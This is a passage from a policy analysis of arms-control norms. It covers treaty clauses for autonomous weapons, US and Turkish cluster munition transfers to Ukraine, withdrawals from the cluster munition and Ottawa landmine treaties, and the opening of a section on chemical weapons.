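| Assistance clause like the one on cluster munitions | Proposal | Yes, if the ban covers the militia's use | A's software directly helped that use; A's knowledge, if the clause requires it |

The table omits the September 2026 text, the political declaration and Directive 3000.09 because none of them binds A as a supplier. If A had sent complete armed drones of a kind that the Arms Trade Treaty covers, Articles 7 and 11 would have been A's most demanding obligations, because B's alliance with the militia made both misuse and diversion foreseeable.

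The duty to ensure respect is the only rule now in force that plausibly covers A from the first delivery. A could still ship the weapons if it took reasonable care, and the duty does not apply to the attack that killed only fighters. Existing law leaves A free to make that attack possible, even though it is the important one for someone who objects to machines choosing whom to kill.

### Which clause would settle it

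A transfer ban is easier to enforce because the accuser needs to prove only that A delivered the item. But a ban on transferring autonomous weapons would not cover A, which sent a program without a weapon. The drafters could extend the ban to software and training data made for autonomous targeting, but this would cause repeated disputes over whether it covers civilian programs that recognise people and vehicles.

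An assistance clause would settle A's case without such a list, because it depends on what the help was for. It would also cover training, money and technical advice. But a violation would be hard to prove, because A could say that it licensed the program for terminal guidance and B switched on the search function without telling A. A clause forbidding help that a state "knows or should know" will serve autonomous targeting would make that excuse harder to use. With neither clause, A's position would stay the same, unless the treaty relied on general rules that apply only after something has gone wrong.

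What either clause forbids depends on the scope of the ban. The prohibitions in the December 2025 draft covered attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. If a treaty went no further, helping the militia hunt enemy fighters could remain lawful, but the same help would be a breach if the treaty banned machines from selecting people as targets.

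The strongest design would combine an assistance clause with a transfer ban, as the chemical, mine and cluster munitions treaties do. A transfer ban alone, modelled on the mines protocol, would probably be easier to agree on in the CCW, because the major military powers have accepted that wording before. It would forbid B from arming the militia, and forbid A from supplying B unless B agreed to apply the rules. If the ban also covered software, it would cover most of the example.

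Allies of the United States would probably also ask for a clause like Article 21. With cluster munitions, a member can avoid using the weapon itself while an ally fires it nearby. But allied armies increasingly share data and targeting software, so the program that helps one country's operators find a tank may let another country's drones attack it unaided. If "military cooperation" included sharing such programs, A could describe its shipment as cooperation, and the assistance clause would no longer settle the case. The drafters would have to state that the exception does not cover supplying software or data for autonomous targeting.

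## Cluster munitions: does supply by non-members weaken a ban?

Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions, which many of Ukraine's other backers have banned. Few cases more closely resemble the situation a treaty on autonomous weapons would face. The treaty banning cluster munitions was already in force, neither country had joined it, and campaigners publish a yearly report on who uses, makes and ships these weapons.

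Cluster munitions can be shells, rockets, missiles or bombs. They scatter bomblets, called submunitions, that can lie unexploded for decades. Members of the 2008 convention promise never to use, make or stockpile these weapons, transfer them to anyone, "directly or indirectly", or help others do these things. They must also destroy their stocks within eight years, clear their land within ten and help victims.

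The ban on transfers closed off part of a large trade. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, at least 15 countries had supplied more than 50 types of cluster munition to at least 60 others. The United States was probably the largest exporter. France, Germany and Britain had also exported them before joining the treaty.

### Seven shipments and Ukraine's promises

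The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine. ATACMS is an American ballistic missile, and some versions carry submunitions.

| Announced | Weapon | Submunitions in each |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | 155mm artillery shells | 72 or 88 |
| 21 September 2023 | 155mm artillery shells | 72 or 88 |
| 17 October 2023 | ATACMS missiles, range about 165 km | 950 |
| 12 March 2024 | 155mm artillery shells | 72 or 88 |
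| 24 April 2024 | ATACMS missiles, longer range | 300 |
| 25 September 2024 | Not specified | Not specified |
| 16 October 2024 | Not specified | Not specified |

American officials never disclosed how many munitions they sent. They also did not name the type for the last two shipments, although campaigners asked repeatedly.

Congress has written a moratorium on exporting cluster munitions into the defence budget every year since 2009. As Human Rights Watch (2026) explains, President Biden got around it with the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets a president supply weapons after determining that the aid is "vital to the security interests of the United States" and notifying Congress. In July 2025 a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed an amendment to cut off all funds for such transfers, but the Armed Services Committee rejected it by 42 to 15.

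By then the known shipments had already stopped. The most likely reason is that President Trump ended large-scale military aid to Ukraine, which the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine buys 70 ATACMS missiles, other US weapons from Turkey* describes. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether the norm restrained Washington.

In July 2023, Oleksii Reznikov, then Ukraine's defence minister, publicly promised that Ukraine would fire the cluster munitions only on its own internationally recognised territory, keep them out of cities, and record where it used them. Ukraine would also report to its partners and, after the war, first clear the places where it had used them.

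Ukraine's promise not to use cluster munitions inside Russia looks the weakest. In August 2024 Ukraine's special forces posted a video that appears to show cluster munitions hitting targets in Russia's Kursk region. The Cluster Munition Coalition could not verify reports that Ukraine had fired cluster ATACMS into Russia, but it lists Russia among the places where Ukraine has used cluster munitions. In November 2024 the United States allowed Ukraine to fire ATACMS at targets inside Russia. If those missiles included the cluster versions, the United States loosened a condition it had cited to justify the first shipment.

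The other promises are hard for outsiders to check because Ukraine reports to its partners, not to the public. Russian authorities have repeatedly accused Ukraine of cluster attacks on Horlivka, an occupied city. UN human rights monitors could not verify all of the incidents, but found that images from some were consistent with cluster munitions. In one of these, on 31 January 2025, explosions reportedly injured at least six civilians.

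### The route through Germany

In July 2024 journalists from the German public television programmes Panorama and STRG_F reported that American cluster shells for Ukraine had come from a US Army depot at Miesau, in western Germany. They had crossed Germany, which is a member of the treaty, and Poland, which is not.

Germany's best legal defence is the treaty's definition of a transfer, which involves handing over title to the munitions and control over them "in addition to" moving them into or out of a country. The US Army owned the shells while they were in Germany, so Germany handed over nothing. Germany could also appeal to the article that allows military cooperation with non-members. Critics reply that a state that lets banned weapons cross its land on the way to a war is helping someone use them, whoever owns them.

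Germany's political defence was simpler. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the treaty for Germany as foreign minister in 2008, told the broadcaster ZDF in July 2023 that Germany was still right to oppose cluster munitions but could not stand in America's way in the current situation. He was speaking about the American decision to send the weapons, a year before the journalists reported the route, but the same reasoning would also apply to the route.

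The Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns for the treaty, reports the transit but still concludes that no member has engaged in a prohibited activity since 2008. The members' clean record therefore depends partly on a narrow reading of what they promised. In Búzás's terms, Germany may have kept the letter of the treaty while defeating part of its purpose. However, the shells belonged to an ally with its own rights on German bases, and nobody has shown that Germany intended to get around the rule.

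Journalists could trace these shells to a specific depot, but targeting software would cross a member's territory through a cable or data centre, and the member's government might never learn of it.

### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania had never used, made or stockpiled cluster munitions, and in 2015 it was the lead co-sponsor of the first UN General Assembly resolution supporting the convention. In July 2024 its government decided to leave. It submitted its withdrawal on 6 September, four days before the members' annual meeting, which it did not attend. On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention.

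Lithuania gave its reasons for withdrawing in a note to the UN. It said that no state in its region had followed it into the treaty, that Russia had attacked Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely, and that, after reviewing its defences, it had concluded that it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions". It also promised to choose modern munitions that destroy themselves if they fail to explode, and to keep obeying humanitarian law. Judging by the coalition's summary, the note did not mention the American shipments.

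This is evidence against the claim that supply drove Lithuania out, but it isn't conclusive. A government that depends on American protection would be unlikely to tell the UN that American conduct had made leaving easier. The United States, Lithuania's most powerful ally, had also shipped cluster munitions for a year without losing any allies over it, so Lithuania could reasonably expect Washington not to object to its withdrawal. I know of no evidence that this influenced the decision, whereas Lithuania has publicly cited its fear of Russia.

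At least 47 states expressed regret or concern about Lithuania's decision to leave the treaty, including eight NATO members: Belgium, Britain, Bulgaria, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Portugal. Germany and France are not on the coalition's list, although treaty members adopted a report at their September 2024 meeting in which they "deeply regretted" the decision and urged Lithuania to reconsider.

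Only about 22 governments had expressed concern over the American shipments, fewer than half as many as protested about Lithuania. Part of the difference is legal, since Lithuania was giving up a promise that the United States had never made. But governments also risk much less by criticising Lithuania, so the number of protests reflects the power of the state being criticised as well as the strength of the norm.

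### The American vote and the new contracts

Every year since 2015 the General Assembly has voted on a resolution supporting the treaty. In December 2023, five months after the first shipment, 148 states voted in favour, the most ever, which suggests that supply by a powerful non-member did not quickly weaken the norm. Support then fell. In November 2024, 139 states voted yes in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Only 121 did so in the final vote a month later, but many delegates who usually vote yes were out of the room. In December 2025 the final count was 138, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the coalition's latest report.

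In December 2025 the United States voted no for the first time, having previously abstained. Russia was the only other state to vote no. The timing complicates the claim that supplying the weapons weakens the ban, because the Biden administration shipped them and kept abstaining, while the Trump administration voted against the treaty without any known shipment from American stocks. Sending the weapons to an ally did not by itself make the United States reject the ban, which it did only under a government that wanted them for its own use.

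In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract for Israeli cluster shells. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), the contract restarted Israeli production, five years after the country's last known manufacturer confirmed that it had stopped. The US Army had already chosen an Israeli shell that releases nine submunitions, far fewer than older shells. The United States last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and the last American manufacturer left the business in 2016.

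This purchase was already coming before the Ukraine shipments. In 2018, five years before the first shipment, the army began two research programmes to replace its old cluster shells. The shipments emptied some of the old stocks, so the war may have sped up the purchase.

Russia has also received cluster munitions from abroad. In early May 2025 Ukrainian soldiers posted photographs of an unexploded submunition with Korean markings, the first public evidence that North Korea makes and transfers these weapons. At first it was unclear whether North Korean troops had fired it or Russia had bought it. By September 2026 the coalition had concluded that North Korea supplied cluster munitions to Russia, but had not established when. North Korea has offered no public justification, and it seems unlikely that a state under UN sanctions for its nuclear weapons needed an American precedent.

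### The Turkish stocks

On 3 August 2026 the State Department notified Congress that it was ready to let Turkey pass old American-designed weapons to Ukraine. The notice, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), covers 12 rocket launchers, 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells of 203mm calibre. They would go through three Turkish companies, two American ones, and VTIC International, a private company from Bulgaria, which is a member of the treaty. A separate notice in the Congressional Record (2026) covers 70 ATACMS missiles and names no Bulgarian company. The launchers, rockets and shells originally cost $256 million, a figure often reported as the size of the deal. Ukraine's price is not public.

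In 2021 Turkey told the treaty's president that it had not transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to. It apparently did not mean to make the change public. According to an account in the Turkish daily Cumhuriyet, relayed by Nazli (2026) in *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, suppliers commonly split a sensitive deal into batches small enough to avoid a public notice to Congress, but Turkish officials failed to do so. Official sources then denied that two state-owned companies named in the notices were involved.

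If Cumhuriyet is right about the practice, the public record omits some transfers, and "at least seven" American shipments is only a minimum for the total from all countries. Turkey's wish for secrecy could reflect the stigma or its close ties with Russia. Bianet's *Türkiye misket mühimmatı transfer etmeyeceğini açıklamıştı, Ukrayna için ABD’den izin istedi* (2026) reports that Russia demanded explanations from Ankara and Washington.

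Congress had 15 days to object. Both chambers were in recess (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye*, 2026), and the period ended without opposition. News outlets had expected deliveries to begin in late August, but at the end of that month Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara said the two sides were still negotiating. On 8 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) still described the transfer as a plan. I have found no report of a delivery since, so I treat the deal here as an authorised plan.

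Bulgaria's position is awkward because it was among the states that protested at Lithuania's withdrawal, and Article 9 of the treaty requires members to prevent and punish banned activities by anyone under their jurisdiction, including private companies. Germany could argue that it had no connection with the American depot, but Bulgaria can hardly argue the same about 47,000 cluster shells if VTIC arranges their delivery. Bulgaria's defence minister, Dimitar Stoyanov, has announced that the country will stop sending arms to Ukraine, according to TRT Haber's *Bulgaristan hükümeti Ukrayna'ya silah sevkiyatını durduruyor*, but a halt to government deliveries may not bind a private broker.

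Newspapers also reported that Greece planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another treaty member. The coalition could not confirm that the transfer happened.

### What the Turkish weapons would leave behind

The deal is large. Its shells, rockets and missiles hold about 10.15 million submunitions, more than four fifths of them in the shells. For comparison, the treaty's members have together destroyed 179 million since 2008.

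Nobody has published a reliable failure rate for these weapons, so the number that would fail to explode is uncertain. In 2023 American officials said that the 155mm shells for Ukraine had a failure rate below 2.35 percent, but kept the test data classified. Older data for the submunitions in those shells show rates of 6 to 14 percent, and wind, soft soil and dense vegetation can raise the rate. The table applies these rates to the Turkish stocks.

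| Weapon | Number | Submunitions in each | Total | Duds at 2.35% | Duds at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M39 ATACMS missiles | 70 | 950 | 66,500 | about 1,600 | about 9,300 |
| M26 rockets | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 | about 38,200 | about 227,600 |
| 203mm shells | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 | about 198,800 | about 1,184,400 |
| All | 49,594 | | 10,151,956 | about 239,000 | about 1,421,000 |

The rates fit the 203mm shells best, because they share a submunition with the 155mm shells, while the rockets and missiles carry other types. The Turkish shells are old. The United States retired its own in 1994, along with the guns that fired them, so I expect the lower rate to be too optimistic.

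In 2025 the treaty's members with contaminated land cleared 114 square kilometres and destroyed 64,898 remnants of cluster munitions. Even at a dud rate of 2.35 percent, the Turkish weapons would leave more than three times as many duds as those countries destroyed that year. At 14 percent they would leave about 22 times as many. Ukraine may well fire many of these weapons onto land that is already mined, which was part of Zając's defence of the earlier shipments, but someone will still have to clear the duds.

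### Where the ban has held

Even so, members have kept the treaty's central promises for 18 years. Nobody has confirmed any use by a member since states adopted the treaty in 2008, and the coalition knows of no unlawful transfer by one since the treaty took effect in 2010. All 42 members that declared stocks have destroyed them. Six keep small numbers for research and training.

This includes Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and others that have sent Ukraine many other weapons. (They had destroyed most of their stocks years earlier, so in many cases they had nothing to send. The treaty still did the work, only sooner.)

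Members also enforce the ban at home, at least when someone reports a violation. In June 2024, companies from India and South Korea advertised cluster munitions at an arms fair in Paris, although French law forbids such advertising. The organisers shut down the displays after Amnesty International's French branch alerted them.

Some non-members also observe parts of the norm. By mid-2025 the Cluster Munition Coalition had recorded no use in the recent fighting in Sudan, where the government had used the weapon before, and none in Syria since the fall of Bashar al-Assad. Israel and Cambodia protested against alleged cluster munition attacks on them. The coalition (2025) takes this as a sign that the stigma reaches beyond the treaty. I give the protests less weight, because victims protest against most weapons and Israel signed its contract to make cluster munitions a few months after its protest.

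The treaty is also still gaining members, though slowly. Since the first American shipment, two states have joined, South Sudan in August 2023 and Vanuatu in September 2025, and one has left. Growth had slowed long before that shipment. Forty states ratified before the treaty took effect in 2010, 46 in the next five years and ten in the five years after that. Only one signatory, Nigeria, has ratified since 2021, and it did so before the shipments began.

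### How much of the damage comes from supply

Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains much of what has happened since. Russia fired cluster munitions on the first day, 24 February 2022. Ukraine reportedly first used them on 6 or 7 March 2022, when its forces fired rockets from their own arsenal at the village of Husarivka. Ukraine had therefore already used them when American shipments began 16 months later, but the shipments gave it far more to fire and kept it firing after its own stocks ran low.

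The casualty figures mostly reflect Russia's conduct, too. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, compared with 314 in 2024. At least 927 of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine. (The 2024 count left out soldiers, but civilians made up 87 percent of the 2025 casualties whose status was recorded, so most of the rise is real.) Several of the worst known attacks were Russian strikes on cities, including one on Sumy in April 2025 that killed 35 people and wounded 117. Casualties from Ukrainian fire are much harder to count because investigators can't reach the front or the occupied areas.

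States near Russia, including Lithuania, account for many of the other changes. The coalition found evidence of new production in four countries in its 2025 report and in nine in its 2026 report. The countries added include Poland and Romania, which both border Ukraine and have not joined the treaty. Governments that expect a Russian attack don't need an American example to see why a weapon that stops infantry is useful.

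I think supply still has a real, though narrower, effect. The weapons could not have reached Ukraine from Turkey without American consent, so Washington's decision matters directly, whatever its effect on anyone's beliefs. The shipments also involved member states in minor ways, through a depot in Germany and possibly a broker in Bulgaria. And the State Department now justifies the Turkish transfer partly on the grounds that Ukraine "already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type". The department may only mean that no new technology will spread, but each delivery makes it easier to describe the next one as nothing new.

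Thailand's use of cluster munitions is the hardest to attribute to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because Thailand is far from Russia and was not fighting for its existence. It voted for the UN resolution supporting the treaty in December 2024, then used the weapons in a border conflict with Cambodia in July 2025. Its army insisted that it aimed them only at military targets. Iran used cluster munitions repeatedly against Israel in 2026. Neither government is known to have cited the American shipments. Thailand's use of the weapons after its vote is a good reason not to infer too much from UN vote counts on autonomous weapons.

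### Rosert's forecast three years on

Rosert predicted that the norm would survive Ukraine's last-resort exception, and this has mostly been right among the treaty's members. They have not used or openly supplied cluster munitions, and 47 states objected when one member left the treaty.

Outside the treaty, the record is worse than she hoped, and the justifications have become thinner. American officials explained the first shipment at length. The State Department's August 2026 notice mentioned human rights and arms control in a single general phrase, and gave Turkey's wish to "reduce its inventory of older defense articles" as one of two reasons for the deal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a formal notice to Congress is always drier than a press briefing, but nobody seems to have thought this transfer needed a briefing. That fits the supply view's prediction that suppliers would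 gradually stop explaining themselves.

Cluster munitions have also not remained a weapon of last resort. Thailand used them without an emergency like Ukraine's, and the United States is buying them for its own army. The war in Ukraine continues, so the part of the forecast about whether the shipments will end with it remains untested.

Supply by non-members has probably not weakened the ban much among states that accepted it, but it has probably made cluster munitions somewhat more normal among states that did not. I'm less confident of the second claim, because it rests on a few cases that each have another possible explanation. The campaign group Humanity & Inclusion (2026) is less cautious, saying that Lithuania's withdrawal "further erodes" the norm. The withdrawal did shrink the treaty's membership, but that does not show what caused it.

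Several things would change my mind, most of all what Bulgaria does about VTIC. If it blocks or prosecutes the company, the treaty will have restrained a member's private sector in the middle of a war that member cares about. If the shells are shipped and other members say nothing, the clean record on transfers will effectively be over. If a member far from Russia withdrew, fear of invasion could not explain it, so the withdrawal would also be strong evidence for the supply view, particularly if its ministers cited the American shipments. Lithuania's cabinet papers or parliamentary debates could show whether those shipments came up there.

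Investigations into two other cases are still open. Cluster munitions were used in northern Mali in May 2026, and Mali is a member. If its own forces were responsible, that would be the first confirmed use by a member. The coalition's researchers could not verify allegations that Israel, the United States, or both used them in Iran in 2026, the researcher Nicolo Scarpat told The National for *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). American use would challenge the norm much more directly than American transfers to Ukraine have, and it would make the effects of supply even harder to isolate.

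## Landmines: do members keep a ban when war comes close?

Ukraine never promised to give up cluster munitions, but it belongs to the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, whose members promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. When the United States, which is not a member, sent Ukraine such mines in late 2024, it was helping Ukraine break that promise. Within little more than a year, five other members, all bordering Russia, had left the treaty.

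An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near. Nobody can aim it at a particular person, as the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) points out, so it may kill a soldier or a child. Critics of autonomous targeting similarly object that soldiers put the weapon in place but no person chose the victim. That makes the mine treaty a useful precedent for a ban on machines that attack people.

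### American mines for a treaty member

The trade in mines largely stopped before the treaty existed. The United States adopted a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and a "de facto global ban" on international transfers has applied since the mid-1990s, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. The ban lasted about thirty years, although the United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that in this period the United States also made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for mine clearance.

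In November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine, which had asked for them, and in December it announced a second delivery. It called this a "limited exception" to its policy against transfers. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, said that Russian infantry was now advancing on foot ahead of its vehicles and that Ukraine needed something to slow it down. Campaigners protested against the American decision at the treaty members' review conference in Cambodia that November.

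Ukraine broke the treaty by accepting the mines, but the United States was not a member and so was not bound by it. The United States probably was not responsible for helping Ukraine's breach either, because Article 16 covers only acts that would also be wrongful if the helper committed them. A member that sent the same mines would have violated both the treaty's ban on transfers and its assistance clause.

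Ukraine had already fallen short as a member. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stocks, and it is still investigating reports that its forces used mines around Izium in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). By investigating, Ukraine at least accepted that such use would be wrong. Since then, photos and videos on social media have increasingly pointed to Ukrainian use, though its scale is unclear. Ukrainians also appear to be making mines, including some for drones to drop.

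### The suspension and the five withdrawals

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended that their countries leave the treaty. Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. All five governments then notified the UN that they were withdrawing, and the withdrawals took effect six months later.

| Country | Filed notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
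| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

On 29 June 2025, two days after the Baltic states filed, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would withdraw too. But under the treaty's rule for members at war, a withdrawal notice would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July Ukraine instead told the UN that it had suspended the treaty with effect from 18 July, citing the Vienna Convention, which sets the general rules for treaties. By August 2026 Ukraine had not filed a notice of withdrawal, according to Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*.

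The Vienna Convention allows suspension in some cases, for example after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. War is hard to call unforeseen here, because the Ottawa Treaty bans a weapon of war and has a clause about members at war. Several states objected to Ukraine's claim. Ukraine stayed away from the members' meeting in Geneva in December 2025, which affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with the other members.

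The same meeting expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. Some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others said that mines had no military value that could justify the harm.

On 2 December, the second day of the meeting, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive reversing a 2022 Biden administration policy that limited American use of mines to the Korean peninsula. Commanders will be able to decide where to lay "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time but are still banned under the treaty. It is unclear whether the Trump administration has sent Ukraine any more mines.

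### What the governments dispute

The five departing states gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason, and their position is that a total ban is wrong for a country next to Russia. They put national defence above the ban, rather than arguing that their mines fell outside the definition or that the treaty permitted an exception. Under the coding that Lesch and colleagues used for the International Criminal Court, this would count as a dispute over validity. The dispute is limited, however. In their joint recommendation, the Baltic states and Poland promised to keep observing humanitarian law. All five also remain bound by the CCW's older protocol on mines, which requires armies to fence and mark minefields of ordinary mines, and requires mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves.

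Ukraine's case is closer to the American torture memos. Ukraine accepts the treaty and says the law of treaties lets it suspend its obligations, so formally it disputes how the treaty applies. But members promised to keep the ban "under any circumstances", so an exception for war contradicts the treaty's central promise.

| Government | Position | Kind of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Supplies mines as a "limited exception" to its own policy | Application |
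| Ukraine, 2025 | Says it may suspend the treaty during the war | Application in form, validity in substance |
| The five departing states, 2025 | Say that the threat from Russia requires them to leave | Validity, for countries in their position |
| United States, 2025 | Removes geographical limits on its own use | Validity |
| Cambodia, 2025 | Denies laying mines on the Thai border | Neither: it disputes the facts |

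Cambodia's denial matters because it came during fighting, in the same border conflict in which Thailand defended its use of cluster munitions. Both countries had renounced mines. Thailand accused Cambodia of using them and Cambodia denied it, so neither challenged the ban. Ukraine investigated reports of its own mine use in 2022, but by 2025 it was defending a right to suspend the ban. Zimmermann and colleagues would expect this shift to weaken the norm, particularly if Ukraine's friends come to accept it. The treaty's other members did not accept it in December 2025.

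### Whether the American transfer caused anything

The joint recommendation to leave came four months after the first American announcement, so the dates allow for a causal link. *Lebanon joins the Ottawa Treaty*, by the campaign group Humanity & Inclusion, lists the transfer and Russia's extensive use of mines among the things undermining the treaty.

Proximity to Russia seems to explain the withdrawals better than the US transfer does. All of the treaty's members could see what the United States had done, but only neighbours of Russia left. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, all six belonged to the treaty, and five of them left. If the transfer had weakened the ban generally, at least one country elsewhere should have left too.

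Some of these governments also had doubts before the transfer. Lithuania decided to leave the cluster munitions treaty in July 2024, four months before the United States announced it would send mines. Finland and Poland joined the mine treaty only in 2012, long after most of Europe.

An event closer in time to the joint recommendation was the United States' pause in military aid to Ukraine in early March 2025, about two weeks before the Baltic and Polish ministers made their recommendation. The pause gave governments that rely on American protection good reason to want weapons of their own. Its influence on the recommendation is an inference from the timing, but it fits the choice of a cheap weapon that slows an invader until help arrives.

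Norway, the exception among the six, borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so fear of Russia does not by itself determine whether a state leaves. Norway hosted the 1997 Oslo conference that adopted the treaty, and it still pays for mine clearance abroad. A government with a long record of promoting a ban has more to lose by leaving it. Norway's border with Russia is also short and lies in the far north, where mines may be less useful.

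The transfer may have mattered more for Ukraine. After openly asking for American mines and receiving them, Ukraine could no longer plausibly deny that it was breaking the treaty, and the suspension gave it a legal argument for what it was already doing. But its foreign ministry blamed the suspension on Russia's mass use of mines, which it said created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). And since Zelensky's announcement came two days after the Baltic notices, the neighbours' example may have influenced Ukraine as much as the American example did. Ukraine also had old stocks and its own workshops, so it did not depend on the United States for mines.

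The transfer probably had little to do with the change in American policy. American policy on mines has changed with the party in office, and the first Trump administration had already dropped similar limits on mine use in January 2020, nearly five years before any mines went to Ukraine.

If supplying others weakens a ban, new suppliers should eventually appear. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists no transfers besides the two American ones, though Iran advertised mines for export. The next test will be in Europe, where Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines. The CCW protocol allows sales to states that apply it, including Ukraine. If a former member of the treaty sold mines to Ukraine, it would be the first state to clearly imitate the American transfer, although fear of Russia would again be part of the reason.

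### What has held

The treaty has 162 members, four fewer than before the withdrawals. Three states joined in 2025 and 2026. Two of them, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, are Pacific island countries that do not expect a land war, so they gave up little. Lebanon is better evidence because it joined during an invasion, on 1 May 2026. Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* contrasts Lebanon's choice with that of the European states. Still, Lebanon has long had to clear mines from its land and may see less military use for them than a country planning to hold a border against Russian infantry.

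Many members have also destroyed their stockpiles. Landmine Monitor counts 94 states that have done so, for a total of more than 55 million mines. Only Greece and Ukraine have missed the treaty's deadline and still hold stocks. Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but this paused in 2025. A state that has destroyed its mines can't quickly return to using them, so three of the departing countries are planning new factories.

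By December 2025, at least 22 members had expressed concern about the five withdrawals, as had the ICRC, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates. At least 80,000 Europeans had signed a petition against leaving. But 47 states had objected when Lithuania alone left the cluster munitions treaty. The two state counts may not be strictly comparable, and the December meeting, which 126 states attended, collectively expressed regret. Even so, the lower number of objecting states fits the supply view's prediction of fewer protests over time, though it could also reflect sympathy for countries that feel threatened.

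*Landmine Monitor 2026* counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020 and 10 percent more than in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But the figures mostly reflect events outside the treaty. Myanmar, which never joined, had the most casualties, 1,891, slightly fewer than the year before. Casualties in Syria, also a non-member, rose from 1,015 to 1,602, an increase equal to about nine tenths of the worldwide rise. A co-author of the Monitor explained in the Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) that Syrians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government to land that was already mined. The worldwide total therefore cannot show whether members are keeping the ban.

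Ukraine is the worst case of a member breaking the ban in wartime. Mine Action Review describes its use, production and stockpiling of mines as "the most serious violations in the history of the Convention", while noting that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale. No other member, however, has followed Ukraine in claiming a right to suspend the treaty. The members' next annual meeting, scheduled for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in Geneva, will be the first since all five withdrawals took effect.

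### What a peacetime rule on autonomous weapons would face

Most states that might adopt a ban on autonomous targeting are at peace, as nearly all the mine treaty's members were when they joined. The countries that later left did so because they expected to face Russian infantry. A ban on drones that choose human targets would take away another weapon against infantry, so the same governments would probably come under pressure to leave it too. They would be less likely to leave over a rule that limited autonomous attacks on tanks or artillery but still allowed them within a marked area.

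A ban on autonomous targeting would also be much easier to leave. Poland can withdraw from the mine treaty in six months, but it still has to build mines before it can lay them. An army with armed drones could have its targeting software ready on the day its notice ran out. A longer notice period would help, though a government that feared an attack might then leave before the crisis began.

The Ottawa Treaty does not let members leave while they are at war. This clause kept Ukraine a member but did not make it comply. Because Ukraine is still a member, the others could declare that it remains bound, and they can hold it to the ban when the war ends. A similar clause in a treaty on autonomous weapons would preserve that claim, but it would not stop a country that was losing a war from switching on a weapon's autonomous search function.

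The CCW protocol on mines suggests another safeguard. The five states that left the Ottawa Treaty were still bound by the protocol's weaker rules, which they had accepted separately. Most proposals on autonomous weapons would put the prohibitions and the restrictions into one instrument, so a state that left because of the prohibitions would also escape the restrictions. With two protocols, a government could give up the ban on targeting people and still have to limit where and for how long its drones may search. Negotiators would have to accept the risk that some states would join only the weaker protocol.

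The record on transfers is more encouraging for the period before a treaty exists. The American moratorium of 1992 came five years before the Ottawa Treaty, and the wider halt lasted three decades, even though several major military powers never joined. Exporters of autonomous weapons could adopt a similar moratorium now, without waiting for the talks that run to 2028. But the halt on mines ended when an important ally asked for them while under attack. Drones that can find and attack soldiers without a pilot would be useful to the same ally today, so a moratorium on them would immediately face the same pressure.

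## Chemical weapons: what happens when an ally's use is tolerated?

When Ukraine claimed a right to suspend the landmine treaty in 2025, the other members rejected the claim, although many of them were arming Ukraine. Western governments responded much less firmly when Iraq used poison gas against Iranian soldiers in the 1980s. The attacks went on for about five years, while states that did not want Iran to win said little or helped Iraq in other ways. Yet by 1993 many of the same states had agreed on a far stronger ban on chemical weapons. Syria and Russia have since been accused of breaking it, so their cases test how well the prohibition's recovery has lasted.

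### Iraq: silence, then a stronger ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which Iraq had joined, banned the use of chemical weapons in war. It did not ban making, storing or selling them, so companies could supply Iraq without breaking an international ban. Much of what they sold was ordinary industrial material. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes, but one reaction turns it into mustard gas. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of it, and West German firms helped build Iraq's main chemical weapons plant.

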